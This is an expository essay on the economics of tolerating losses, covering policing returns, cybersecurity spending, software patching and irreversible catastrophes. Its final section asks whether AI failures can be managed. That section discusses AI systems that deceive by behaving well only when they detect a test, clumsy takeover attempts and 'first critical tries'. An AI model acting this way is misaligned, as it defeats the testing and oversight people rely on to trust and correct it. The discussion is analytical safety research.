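The evidence for this is weaker than the headline figure suggests. The margin of error around 0.47 is plus or minus 0.34, so the range runs from 0.13 to 0.81 and includes the break-even point. The return also depends on the value of a life, which Chalfin and McCrary set at $7 million. At $2.1 million, one of the lower estimates in the literature, the return falls to about 80 cents per dollar spent, which would mean the cities have too many police. However, the study did not correct for cities hiring police in response to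 crime, which probably makes its estimates too low, and it left out offenses such as drunk driving.

*Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) extended the data to 2018 and added a second method based on federal police-hiring grants, which changed the number of officers for reasons largely unrelated to local crime. The two methods gave fairly similar estimates. Each additional officer prevented between 0.06 and 0.1 homicides a year, so saving one life took 10 to 17 officers and cost $1.6 million to $2.7 million. This is well below $7 million, even before counting the other crimes the officers prevented. Relative to population, homicides fell twice as much for Black victims as for white victims.

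Some kinds of enforcement are not worth their cost, even if ordinary hiring has a high return. *Do Military Deployments Reduce Crime?*, a working paper on the National Guard troops sent to Washington, DC, in August 2025, found fewer robberies and thefts, more assaults with dangerous weapons, and no detectable change in homicides. The benefits over 30 days came to $6.45 million and the costs to about $90 million, a return of 7 cents per dollar. A community program in Chicago achieved similar benefits for less than 4 percent of the cost. The same government can therefore spend too much on one kind of prevention and too little on another.

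### Arrests and the use of force

Most estimates of the return on policing count salaries as the cost and omit the effects on people the police stop. Chalfin and colleagues found that each additional officer made 7 to 22 more arrests a year for minor offenses such as drinking violations and drug possession. For those two offenses, the per capita increase was 2.5 to 3 times as large for Black people as for white people. Arrests for serious crimes fell slightly, probably because the larger forces deterred some of them.

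These figures imply roughly 120 to 220 additional minor arrests for each life saved. If a life is worth $7 million, each arrest would have to do about $25,000 to $36,000 of harm to cancel the benefit. Most minor arrests probably do less harm than that, but some lead to a lost job or a violent encounter.

Holz, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Policing*, estimated how people weigh police use of force against crime. They asked 1,035 American renters to choose among hypothetical homes that differed in rent, crime, police use of force and other features. Renters would pay $9 a month to have one fewer violent crime a year per 10,000 residents, and $35 to have one fewer use of force. On these figures, renters consider a use of force about as bad as four violent crimes.

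The researchers then studied Chicago, where police officers work four days and take two off. Because the groups on this rotation differ in size, the number of officers on duty varies for reasons unrelated to that day's crime. Adding an ordinary patrol officer had no detectable effect on violent crime or the use of force. Adding a tactical officer, who looks for crime instead of answering calls, prevented violent crime worth about $600,000 a year, four times the officer's salary of about $150,000.

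But tactical officers used force once for every 2.3 violent crimes they prevented. At the renters' prices, that force cost about $1 million a year, so the best estimate is that an additional tactical officer did more harm than good, though the margin of error includes no net effect. Holz and colleagues also reexamined four earlier studies that hadn't measured force, including the one by Chalfin and McCrary. They calculated that those studies' favorable results would reverse if new officers used force more than once for every five violent crimes they prevented.

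The survey described force as any physical contact by an officer to make someone comply, without separating justified from unjustified force. Someone who sees little social cost in justified force would put a lower price on the Chicago incidents and might reach the opposite conclusion.

### Why responses to deterrence vary

In Becker's model, a government can make up for a lower chance of capture with harsher punishment. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reviewed two decades of research and found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to job opportunities, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment. If severity does deter less than policing, a government that cuts police and lengthens sentences may end up with more crime for the same money.

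Even estimates of how much police reduce crime vary widely. In the American studies that Chalfin and McCrary compared with their own, a 1 percent increase in police reduced violent crime by an estimated zero to 1.13 percent. Many of these estimates were imprecise, so chance explains some of the spread.

MacLeod and Rivera (2024), in *Positive Incentives*, offer another explanation, which treats deterrence as a tax on income from crime. Suppose someone with no other income needs $300 a week for rent and debts, and a theft brings in $100 after allowing for the risk of punishment, so they steal three times a week. If more policing reduces the gain to $75, they have to steal four times. Someone with a decent job would probably steal less. In the model, deterrence can therefore increase crime among the neediest people, while giving them money always reduces it. If the model is right, the return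 on policing in one city may be a poor guide to the return in another with different wages and public benefits.

### Estimating security losses from breach records

To measure the return on security spending, a researcher has to know how much the chance of a breach falls as a firm spends more. That requires data on spending and attacks from many firms, including those that had no breaches. Public records usually cover only firms that were breached, and they rarely include the security budget.

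Carfora and Orlando (2024), in *Application of the Gordon Loeb model to security investment metrics*, show how much one can do with such records. They used a list of American data breaches compiled by a nonprofit organization, restricted to the years 2010 to 2019. It includes the cause of each breach and the number of personal records exposed, but not the financial loss. Their method has three steps:

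1. They estimated how often a business has a breach. In their fitted model, the chance of at least one in a year is 9 percent.
2. They divided breaches into attacks, about two-thirds of the total, and accidents such as lost laptops, and estimated the number of records exposed in each type.
3. They simulated many possible years and used formulas from earlier research to convert the exposed records into dollars.

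This estimates the expected loss, one of the inputs to the Gordon-Loeb model. Because the list doesn't show what each business spent on protection, it can't be used to estimate the breach probability function. Carfora and Orlando took the function from Gordon and Loeb's class I, so any optimum they calculate depends on that choice.

The expected loss is uncertain too. The list omits undisclosed breaches, and a formula based on the number of records gives the same loss for a stolen mailing list as for an equal number of stolen medical records.

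Total spending on cybersecurity doesn't show whether it is near the optimum either. An industry forecast that Carfora and Orlando cite put the world market at $194 billion in 2024, which is compatible with overspending, underspending, or large budgets for the wrong protections. The evidence is too weak to say whether a typical firm spends too much or too little on cybersecurity, whereas for policing there is at least a rough estimate of what another dollar buys.

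### Which software flaws to fix

Firms routinely leave known flaws in their software unfixed. Installing a fix takes staff time, can interrupt work and sometimes breaks other programs. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by November 13. Another count was 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. According to VulnCheck, attackers use only about 1.4 percent of published flaws, a share that has remained steady.

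In a hypothetical example, a firm has 1,000 known flaws, each costs $500 to fix, and an attack through any one of them would cost $20,000. Attackers will use 14 of the flaws, but the firm doesn't know which. Fixing everything would cost $500,000 and prevent $280,000 of losses. If the firm can identify 100 flaws that include 12 of the 14, it can spend $50,000 to prevent $240,000 of losses. Fixing the other 900 would cost $450,000 and prevent the remaining $40,000.

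The saving comes from knowing which flaws are dangerous. Many firms rely on severity scores, which run from 0 to 10 and describe how much damage a flaw could do. *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone* (2026), by the consultant Carl Heaton, found evidence of attacks for only 626 of 54,012 flaws with a score of 9 or higher. A firm that fixed all of these flaws and no others would fix about 86 for each one that attackers had used anywhere. It would also miss 1,107 of the 1,733 exploited flaws in his data, because they had lower scores. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends also considering whether attackers are using a flaw, whether they can reach the affected system, and how much the business depends on that system.

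Firms that wait for evidence of attacks may act too late. In November 2026, VulnCheck set up deliberately vulnerable copies of OpenEMR, a free program for medical records, to see who would attack them. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that attackers began using five new flaws within 24 hours of the flaws being added to the public catalogue. They eventually used eight flaws, none of which appeared on the US government's list of exploited flaws, so a clinic that fixed only the flaws on that list would have remained open to all eight.

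VulnCheck attributes most of the sharp rise in published software flaws to people searching for them with AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that researchers are now examining programs they once largely ignored. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* explains that some of the increase comes from two large cataloguers adding old records. It also reports that the number of flaws needing urgent attention has stayed flat. The rise therefore does not mean that software became twice as dangerous in a year.

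That is hard to reconcile with VulnCheck's steady 1.4 percent. The same share of twice as many flaws would mean about 1,400 exploited flaws instead of about 670. Differences in counting may explain the conflict. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks, warns against dividing one count by the other, since the number of published flaws has grown partly because more organizations can now register them. Attackers have also had less time to exploit new flaws.

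Many researchers and firms are finding flaws with AI. Cornelißen reports that by November 9, VulnCheck had credited only 442 of the year's new flaws, about 0.5 percent, to Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding flaws with AI. Attackers have so far used few AI-discovered flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, put the share at 1 percent in July and cited a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was, for now, helping people find flaws more than helping attackers exploit them. That could change as attackers use AI more.

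### Losses missing from the records

A firm that leaves a flaw unfixed and escapes attack records no loss, just like a firm that fixed it. VulnCheck's copies of OpenEMR attracted more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days. A clinic that ran the same software during those weeks without a breach may have been lucky, but its lack of losses would make its security spending look sufficient.

Those accounts also omit harm to outsiders. About 100,000 medical providers use OpenEMR, and they serve more than 200 million patients. If thieves use a stolen medical record to commit fraud in a patient's name, the patient bears much of the loss. An estimate of optimal security spending based only on clinics' losses from breaches would then be too low.

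Rare disasters may affect the estimates most. Suppose a firm loses $1 million a year to ordinary breaches and also has a 1 percent chance each year of a breach that costs $200 million. Its expected loss is $3 million a year, but there is a 90 percent chance that ten years of records will contain no such disaster. Without one on record, the firm would probably estimate its expected loss at $1 million, a third of the true figure, and base its security budget on that estimate.

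Carfora and Orlando argue that firms should therefore look at the worst cases as well as the average. They use value at risk, a measure from finance. A firm whose value at risk is $5 million at the 99 percent level has a 1 percent chance of losing more than that in a year. This measure draws attention to large losses, but the firm still has to estimate their probability from records that may contain none. Value at risk also ignores how far a loss exceeds the threshold. Two firms can both have a value at risk of $5 million even if losses beyond that would reach $6 million at one firm and put the other out of business.

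## What an unrecoverable loss does to the calculation

Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses from their model of security spending because risk neutrality becomes unrealistic when losses are that large. They assumed that a breach costs less than some very large sum, and they set aside national and public assets, where the loss might be greater. A firm facing such a loss, like the warehouse owner whom a single break-in would bankrupt, should probably spend more on security than the model's optimum.

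The model also treats every loss as a sum of money the firm pays before carrying on. But after an unrecoverable failure, nobody can repair the loss or correct the policy that allowed it.

### Scaling up the loss

We can still work out what the formulas imply beyond their intended limit. In the class I example with β = 1 and v = 1, suppose an attack is certain, so the potential loss L is the cost of a breach. At the best level of spending, the probability of a breach is 1/√(αL), where α is 0.00001.

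| Cost of a breach | Best spending | Accepted chance of a breach | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $100,000 | 50% | $200,000 |
| $40 million | $1.9 million | 5% | $2 million |
| $4 billion | $19.9 million | 0.5% | $20 million |

The accepted probability falls by a factor of ten each time the loss grows a hundredfold, but it never reaches zero, however large the loss.

How fast the accepted risk falls as the loss grows depends on the formula. At a vulnerability of 0.5 and a loss of $400,000, the accepted risk is about 35 percent under both class I and class II. At $4 billion, it is 0.35 percent under class I and only 0.0036 percent under class II. For very large losses, the accepted risk therefore depends on how well protection works at levels of spending that few firms have tried.

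The accepted probability stays above zero only because the model rules out perfect security. The warehouse owner could also close the warehouse, and with the protections listed earlier, closing becomes the cheapest choice once a break-in would cost more than $18.75 million. If people can give up a dangerous activity at a finite cost, a large enough loss makes it optimal to give it up entirely (a corner solution).

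Dropping risk neutrality changes the answer much more. A common assumption about how strongly people dislike risk is that their satisfaction equals −1 divided by their consumption, meaning everything they buy and use. The table shows how much of their consumption they would then give up to remove a 0.5 percent chance of losing various shares of it.

| Share of consumption at risk | Expected loss | Most they would pay to remove the risk |
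|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 0.45% | 4.3% |
| 99% | 0.495% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 0.4995% | 83% |
| 100% | 0.5% | Everything |

The expected loss hardly changes between the third row and the last, but the payment rises from a third of consumption to all of it.

### A rate of losses and a chance of one loss

A shop that accepts a 1 percent fraud rate on 10,000 orders will have about 100 fraudulent ones, almost certainly between 70 and 130, and can add the cost to its prices. A society that accepts a 1 percent chance of its own destruction will lose either everything or nothing. The formula for expected loss is the same in both cases, but only the shop can count on its actual loss being close to the expected one.

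Averaging works when losses are numerous and mostly independent. An insurer of 10,000 warehouses, each with a 2 percent annual chance of a break-in, can expect about 200 claims a year and set its premiums to cover them. If one event could empty every warehouse at once, the insurer might collect premiums for years and then be unable to pay.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, describe this as a difference between thin and fat tails. The tail of a probability distribution covers extreme outcomes. Body weight has a thin tail because nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, while wealth has a fat tail because one person can own more than the poorest two billion. When the tail is thin, the total harm comes from many events and past records are a fair guide to it, but when the tail is fat, most of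 the harm can come from a single event that the records may not contain. Their example is the 2008 financial crisis, which followed two decades of stable data that had misled people who relied on them.

The probability of a unique event is also harder to estimate. Chichilnisky and Heal (1993) noted that doctors can measure a health risk from illness and death records, because many people face the same risk. Nobody can observe enough planets to measure how often carbon dioxide emissions change a climate. People can still judge the probability, and a calculation based on that judgment may still justify accepting some risk. But a society that puts the chance of a unique catastrophe at 1 percent cannot check that figure by counting cases, the way a shop can check its estimated fraud rate within months.

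### Risks that people take repeatedly

A small risk can become a large one if people take it every year. The hazard rate is the probability of failure in a period, given no earlier failure. With a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent. Any constant hazard rate above zero makes eventual failure certain.

The outcome changes if the hazard rate falls fast enough.

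| Years | Chance of survival if the hazard rate stays at 1% | Chance of survival if it starts at 1% and shrinks by 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 92% |
| 50 | 61% | 83% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 82% |
| Forever | 0% | 82% |

In the last column, the yearly hazard rates add up to only 20 percent over unlimited time. Surviving forever is possible only if this sum is finite. If the hazard rate falls too slowly, failure is still certain eventually. For example, if the rate is 1/100 in the first year, 1/101 in the second, 1/102 in the third and so on, the chance of survival is about 50 percent after a century and 9 percent after a thousand years, and keeps falling toward zero.

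Cutting the initial hazard rate to 0.5 percent would raise the chance of lasting survival from 82 to about 90 percent, and so would doubling its yearly decline to 10 percent.

Repetition can also reverse the usual pattern of diminishing returns. If a break-in costs $1 million, cutting its yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points saves an average of $1,000 a year, whether the probability starts at 1 percent or 0.2 percent. But if a failure ends everything, the average time until it happens is one divided by its yearly probability. A permanent cut from 1 to 0.9 percent adds about 11 years to that average, while a cut from 0.2 to 0.1 percent adds 500. The second cut therefore justifies spending about 45 times as much as the first, assuming distant years matter as much as near ones. For someone who discounts the future by 5 percent a year, the second cut is worth only about a third more.

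Taleb and colleagues conclude from the mathematics of repeated risk that society should treat any real risk of ruin "as if it were inevitable." They observe that if taking a small risk once seems reasonable, taking it again will seem just as reasonable, and so on until it ends in disaster. That is a good reason to judge a policy by its total risk over time, but how long the disaster takes to arrive also matters a great deal. At a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, the chance of failure reaches one-half after about 69 years. At one in a million a year, it takes about 693,000 years, which leaves far more time to find ways of reducing the risk.

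### Learning from failure

The earlier arguments for tolerating some losses depend on people being able to respond after a loss. A merchant who sees too much fraud tightens the checks, and a city with too many burglaries can hire police. Even a badly chosen policy is then only a temporary mistake, but after an unrecoverable failure nobody can try again with a better one.

Economists have studied a similar problem in conservation. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) showed that a society should be slower to develop a natural area when the development can't be undone and the society is unsure how much it will value the area in the future.

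When a loss can't be undone, waiting to learn more can be better than acting now. Suppose a dam in a valley would be worth $100 million, and the wild valley is worth either $40 million or $140 million, with equal probability. People will learn which next year. The wild valley is worth $90 million on average, so if people had to choose now, building the dam would be better by $10 million. Suppose also that waiting a year would cost $5 million in lost electricity. People could then build the dam if the valley turns out to be worth $40 million, and keep the valley otherwise. They would end up with $100 million or $140 million, an average of $120 million, or $115 million after the cost of waiting. Waiting is therefore $15 million better than building now, even for someone who is risk neutral. If people could remove the dam and restore the valley for free, they would have no reason to wait.

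The same reasoning supports delaying a risky project only if people will learn something useful in the meantime and the delay itself could not cause an unrecoverable loss.

A lack of past failures is only weak evidence that a rare risk is small. Even with a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, there is a 61 percent chance that 50 years will pass without a failure. Taleb and colleagues go further and reject any argument from past safety in cases of ruin, because the decisive evidence comes only after it is too late to act. Yet they also treat ordinary natural variation as practically safe because life has survived it for three billion years. A long enough record is evidence of safety, at least for risks that have stayed the same, but new technologies have no such record.

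Near misses and smaller failures can also teach people about a large failure, if they resemble it and come early enough. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman accepted that waiting to see how bad climate change gets would be sensible if people could reverse the damage quickly, as they often can with smog and soot. But he estimated that about 70 percent of added carbon dioxide remains in the air after 10 years, 35 percent after a century and 20 percent after a thousand years. A warning may therefore come while most people are still alive and comfortable, but too late to prevent the harm.

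### Compensation and punishment

After most crimes and accidents, someone can compensate the victims. A bank refunds a stolen payment, and an insurer pays for goods stolen from a warehouse. Compensation can spread the loss over people who are able to bear it. If a disaster ruins everyone, nobody is left to compensate them.

Punishment after the event also stops working well. As Polinsky and Shavell recognized, fines cannot properly deter people whose assets are worth less than the harm they might do. Suppose a company worth $10 billion is considering a project with a 1 percent chance of doing $10 trillion of harm to other people. The expected harm is $100 billion. After a disaster, a court could take at most the company's $10 billion, so the expected fine is at most $100 million. A risk-neutral company will go ahead if it stands to gain more than $100 million, though the project is worthwhile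 for society only if the gain exceeds $100 billion. If the disaster would also destroy the courts, the expected fine is zero.

This favors rules that apply before any harm occurs. A government could fine the company $10 billion for starting the project without approved safeguards. If detection were certain, the fine would deter the company from breaking the rule for any gain below $10 billion, a hundred times the limit under a fine imposed after the disaster. Officials could also refuse permission and shut the project down. They would have to decide which safeguards are good enough without having seen the failure they are trying to prevent. They might therefore forbid harmless projects or approve dangerous ones, but waiting for a disaster would not give them a better chance to decide.

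### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Some writers argue that cost-benefit analysis fails for the worst risks. The best-known mathematical version of this argument is the "dismal theorem" in Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). The theorem concerns how much consumption people today should give up to have a little more of it in a future that might be disastrous.

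The poorer people become, the more an extra dollar is worth to them. Under the assumption in the earlier table, each tenfold fall in consumption multiplies a dollar's value by 100, so a dollar is worth 100 times as much after a 90 percent fall and 10,000 times as much after a 99 percent fall. If each further tenfold fall is 1,000 times less likely than the one before, the worst cases add little to the average value of a future dollar. If each is only ten times less likely, each adds ten times as much to the average as the one before, and the average is infinite.

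Weitzman argued that uncertainty about probabilities tends to make the expected loss infinite. Suppose future outcomes follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which extreme outcomes are very rare. Someone who knew the curve's exact spread could calculate a finite expected loss. In practice, people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations and allow for the chance that the true spread is larger. This turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which has a similar shape but fatter tails. More observations make the tails thinner, but in his model no finite number makes them thin enough for the expected loss to be finite.

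He illustrated the problem with 22 studies of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. After adding a rough allowance for gases released by thawing soils, he assumed a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain."

Nobody would pay an infinite amount, so Weitzman set a lower limit on consumption. He based it on the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to reduce small risks of death. If the value for a whole civilization is 100 times yearly consumption per person, the limit is about 1 percent of present consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the limit is about 0.1 percent. This limit makes the payment finite, but the payment still depends heavily on a number that nobody knows. In the earlier table, the same change in the worst case, from losing 99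 percent to losing 99.9 percent, raises the payment from a third of consumption to more than four-fifths.

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied in Nordhaus (2009), *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which do not fit many uncertain situations. He developed the criticism in Nordhaus (2010), *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, starting with the theorem's treatment of zero consumption as infinitely bad. On that view, people should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of an impact is one in 10²⁰. Nordhaus thought that real societies would accept so small a risk if preventing it were ruinously expensive.

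He also questioned whether the tails are fat enough. He used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice records to estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. He also studied falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Extreme falls were rare enough that the average value of a future dollar would be infinite only if people were about twice as risk-averse as the earlier table assumes. He considered that more risk aversion than economists normally observe.

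This history is weak evidence about unrecoverable losses because each country in the data survived to report its output, and most could trade with neighbors that had escaped the disaster. A limit on warming does not limit the harm either. As Weitzman argued in his reply, even if temperature has a maximum, the possible loss of welfare may be far larger than anything people have measured.

Nordhaus also objects that the theorem compares outcomes and does not include any policy. If no available policy could stop the largest asteroids, the harm they would do is no reason to choose one policy over another, even if the expected loss is infinite. To choose between policies, a planner would have to know how much each one reduces the worst risks.

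Nordhaus suggested a practical test. An engineer deciding how far to keep buildings from a fault line could plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then for the worst in 1,000 and 10,000 years. If the best distance soon stops changing, even rarer earthquakes don't matter much. If it keeps growing, from 100 meters to 200, 400 and 1,000, the rarest cases determine the answer and no calculation that leaves them out is reliable. He found no convincing case of the extreme kind, but thought the possibility worth watching for and mentioned asteroids and "robotic enslavement" among the candidates.

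Weitzman agreed that the infinity could be removed in many ways, but he complained that each way gives a different answer. He noted that Nordhaus used the disputed assumption about risk in his own climate model, so by objecting to the assumption's extreme results, Nordhaus was in effect admitting that the model's advice depended on it. Weitzman concluded only that economists should report how much their advice changes with their assumptions about the worst cases, not that his theorem justified radical measures at once. Nordhaus's objections leave that modest conclusion largely intact.

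### Taleb's rule against risking ruin

Taleb and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion. They would forbid an action suspected of risking global ruin unless its supporters could show with near certainty that it was safe. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, so a permanent loss does infinite harm. Any probability of such a loss above zero then makes the expected harm infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh it.

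In "The Precautionary Principle," Nassim Taleb and his coauthors limit the principle to harm that can spread through a whole system and cannot be reversed. They exclude nuclear power because they expect the damage from an accident to stay comparatively local, but they include genetically modified crops, which they think could spread harm around the world.

Critics reject applying the rule to genetically modified crops. The Parrott Lab, a plant-science group, summarizes the feared scenario as modified genes spreading until the world depends on one crop, which a disease then destroys, and objects that this ignores biology. A response on the skeptics' website The NESS argues that the rule still depends on how dangerous one thinks a particular crop is and how much safety one demands. It adds that farmers who gave up modified crops would have to rely more on other technologies, which may be riskier.

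That last objection applies well beyond farming. If using a technology and banning it both carry some risk of ruin, both have an infinite expected cost, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. One could choose the option with the lower probability of ruin, but then probabilities matter again. And if even the smallest probability counts, almost everything is forbidden. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, which means deciding, as a risk threshold does, how small a risk has to be before people may ignore it.

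The assumption of infinite harm is also doubtful, since even a very long future is finite. The distinction between local and global harm is still useful without that assumption. If a crop fails in one region, other regions can send food and learn from the mistake, but if it fails everywhere, no unaffected region remains to do so.

### When there are several catastrophes

A society that spends everything on preventing one disaster has nothing left to prevent others, which is a problem for Taleb and colleagues' advice to avoid ruin "at all costs." Martin and Pindyck (2015) found in *Averting Catastrophes* that preventing all of several catastrophes may be a mistake even when preventing each one is worth its cost.

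In their simplest example, two future catastrophes will each halve consumption unless someone prevents them. Preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption, both today and in the future. If satisfaction is again −1 divided by consumption, people would pay up to 40 percent to prevent one of them, so preventing either one alone passes a cost-benefit test.

| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption today | Consumption in the future | Total satisfaction |
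|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| **One** | **0.65** | **0.325** | **−4.62** |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Preventing both catastrophes is better than preventing neither, but preventing only one is best. After paying to prevent one, people have less left to spend, so another sacrifice hurts more. They would then give up only 33 percent of what remains to prevent the other, which is less than the 35 percent that prevention costs.

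Starting with the most valuable project isn't always right either. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, people who can prevent only one of three catastrophes should prevent the first, but people who can prevent as many as they like should prevent the second and third and accept the first.

Martin and Pindyck also made rough estimates for seven real dangers: a deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Preventing any one of them alone was worth more than its estimated cost. But with the same attitude to risk as in the example, society should prevent all but climate change and earthquakes. If people dislike risk twice as strongly, society should prevent climate change but accept bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck stress that the figures are partly guesses, so the results are better evidence that the choices affect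 one another than that any particular choice is right.

In this model, catastrophes reduce consumption and can happen repeatedly, but none of them ends everything. When failures are unrecoverable, removing one danger increases the safety gained by removing another. Suppose a society faces two independent dangers, each with a 1 percent chance of destroying it every year. Its chance of surviving a century is 13 percent. Removing one danger raises that chance to 37 percent, and removing the other as well raises it to 100 percent. Paying for the first project still leaves less money for the second, as in Martin and Pindyck's example, but the second project's larger gain in safety can make removing both dangers worthwhile even when removing only one is not.

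## Whether AI failures can be managed as tolerated losses

If an AI program approves a fraudulent payment, the bank can refund the customer and change the program. But if people lost control of an AI system powerful enough to overrule them, they might not be able to recover. Researchers disagree about whether AI could cause such a failure, and about whether smaller failures would come first and help people learn how to prevent it.

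### The argument that AI safety needs zero failures

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) listed AI failures going back to 1959, including a warning system that falsely reported a nuclear attack in 1983. They concluded that an AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it. Narrow AI handles one kind of task, and they think its failures are about as serious as ordinary security failures, in which people lose money or privacy and occasionally die.

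They expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to be different because a single failure could kill everyone, leaving no second chance. They also expect control to fail completely if it fails at all, whereas security can fail partially, as when a thief copies only part of a database. Cybersecurity therefore aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, while the safety of superintelligence requires that none succeed, which they say no security system can achieve.

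If they are right on both points, the safe choice is not to build superintelligence, a corner solution like closing the warehouse. They doubt that anyone could enforce a ban, because computing keeps getting cheaper, but they believe narrow AI could provide most of the benefits. If so, people would lose much less by giving up superintelligence. The warehouse earned $200,000 a year, and the best protection left a total cost of $50,000. If the owner could earn $180,000 a year in a safer business, closing would cost only $20,000 and would be the better choice.

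The weak point is the word "eventually," because much depends on how long that takes, as it does with Taleb's rule against risking ruin. A list of past failures can't show how rare failures could become. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that professional software typically contains 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines. NASA spends about $30 million a year on one program of 400,000 lines and gets the rate down to 0.01 per 1,000, or about 4 bugs in the whole program. The typical rate would give 6,000 to 20,000.

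Very high reliability is therefore possible for some systems, but it is expensive, and NASA still loses missions to software errors. For AI that might become superintelligent, Williams-King and colleagues recommend formal methods, which give mathematical guarantees that a system stays within stated limits. Such guarantees are harder to get for AI than for a spacecraft, because engineers can specify what a flight program should do, but nobody has a complete specification of safe behavior for an AI that can act almost anywhere.

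### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that alignment, or getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend, must work on the first critical try. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) links that try to the first point at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried.

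The argument applies even if AI improves only slightly each month, because some month's system will still be the first that could take over. All the evidence about safety will come from weaker systems, and people will have to trust that it applies to this one. A comment on the forum post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* contrasts failures people can learn from with a failure that "kills the observer."

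How much the earlier evidence helps depends on how likely dangerous systems are to misbehave during tests. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new system is deceptive and behaves well only when it detects a test. The system passes 300 safety tests. If a deceptive system would detect every test, it would pass all 300, so the chance that this one is deceptive is still 10 percent. If a deceptive system would have an independent 1 percent chance of failing each test, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300. The chance that this one is deceptive then falls to about 0.5 percent.

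*Preparing for a warning shot* notes that AI abilities are uneven, so a system might overestimate what it can do and make a clumsy attempt to take over. A system might also act before it is ready if it expects its developers to change its goals. Carlsmith adds that people could catch such attempts and learn from them. He also points out that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practicing in similar situations where less is at stake. But he recognizes that the central worry about AI is that no safe practice will be similar enough.

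Yudkowsky and Soares draw a different lesson from the moon program in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers, who understood every part of the spacecraft, traced the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, its developers instead retrain it until the behavior becomes rare, usually without finding out what went wrong inside it.

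Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to draw the wrong lessons from early AI disasters. An AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any early disaster will probably come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to create a deadly virus, AI companies might argue that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that even COVID did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025) likewise warns that small disasters won't produce regulation by themselves.

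These are good reasons not to count on learning from small failures, but they don't show that such learning will fail. Better tools for examining the inside of AI systems would make diagnosis easier, and a government could prepare to act on a warning. Lawfare's review of the book calls its thesis unproven and argues that it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system.

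### The argument that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually and to cause failures that people can repair. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that an organization will not trust an AI with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory.

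Narayanan and Kapoor also describe many ways to limit the harm from a failure. Engineers can design a system to stop automatically when it crosses a safety limit, give it access only to what its task requires, and make its actions reversible. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI to look for deception, and rely on defenses outside the system, such as controls on who can move money.

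Their main evidence that firms will take such precautions comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive, and it lost its license and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Social media is their counterexample. It is harder to prove that a recommendation system caused a particular harm, so companies had less reason to make their products safe, and regulators acted slowly.

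Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making society resilient to AI failures, meaning able to limit the harm and recover from it. Their proposals include early warning systems, rules for reporting accidents, and stronger defenses for whatever an attacker might target. They do not claim that society can calculate an optimal number of failures. They point out that an AI catastrophe has no comparable past events and no precise model, so estimates of its probability often differ by orders of magnitude.

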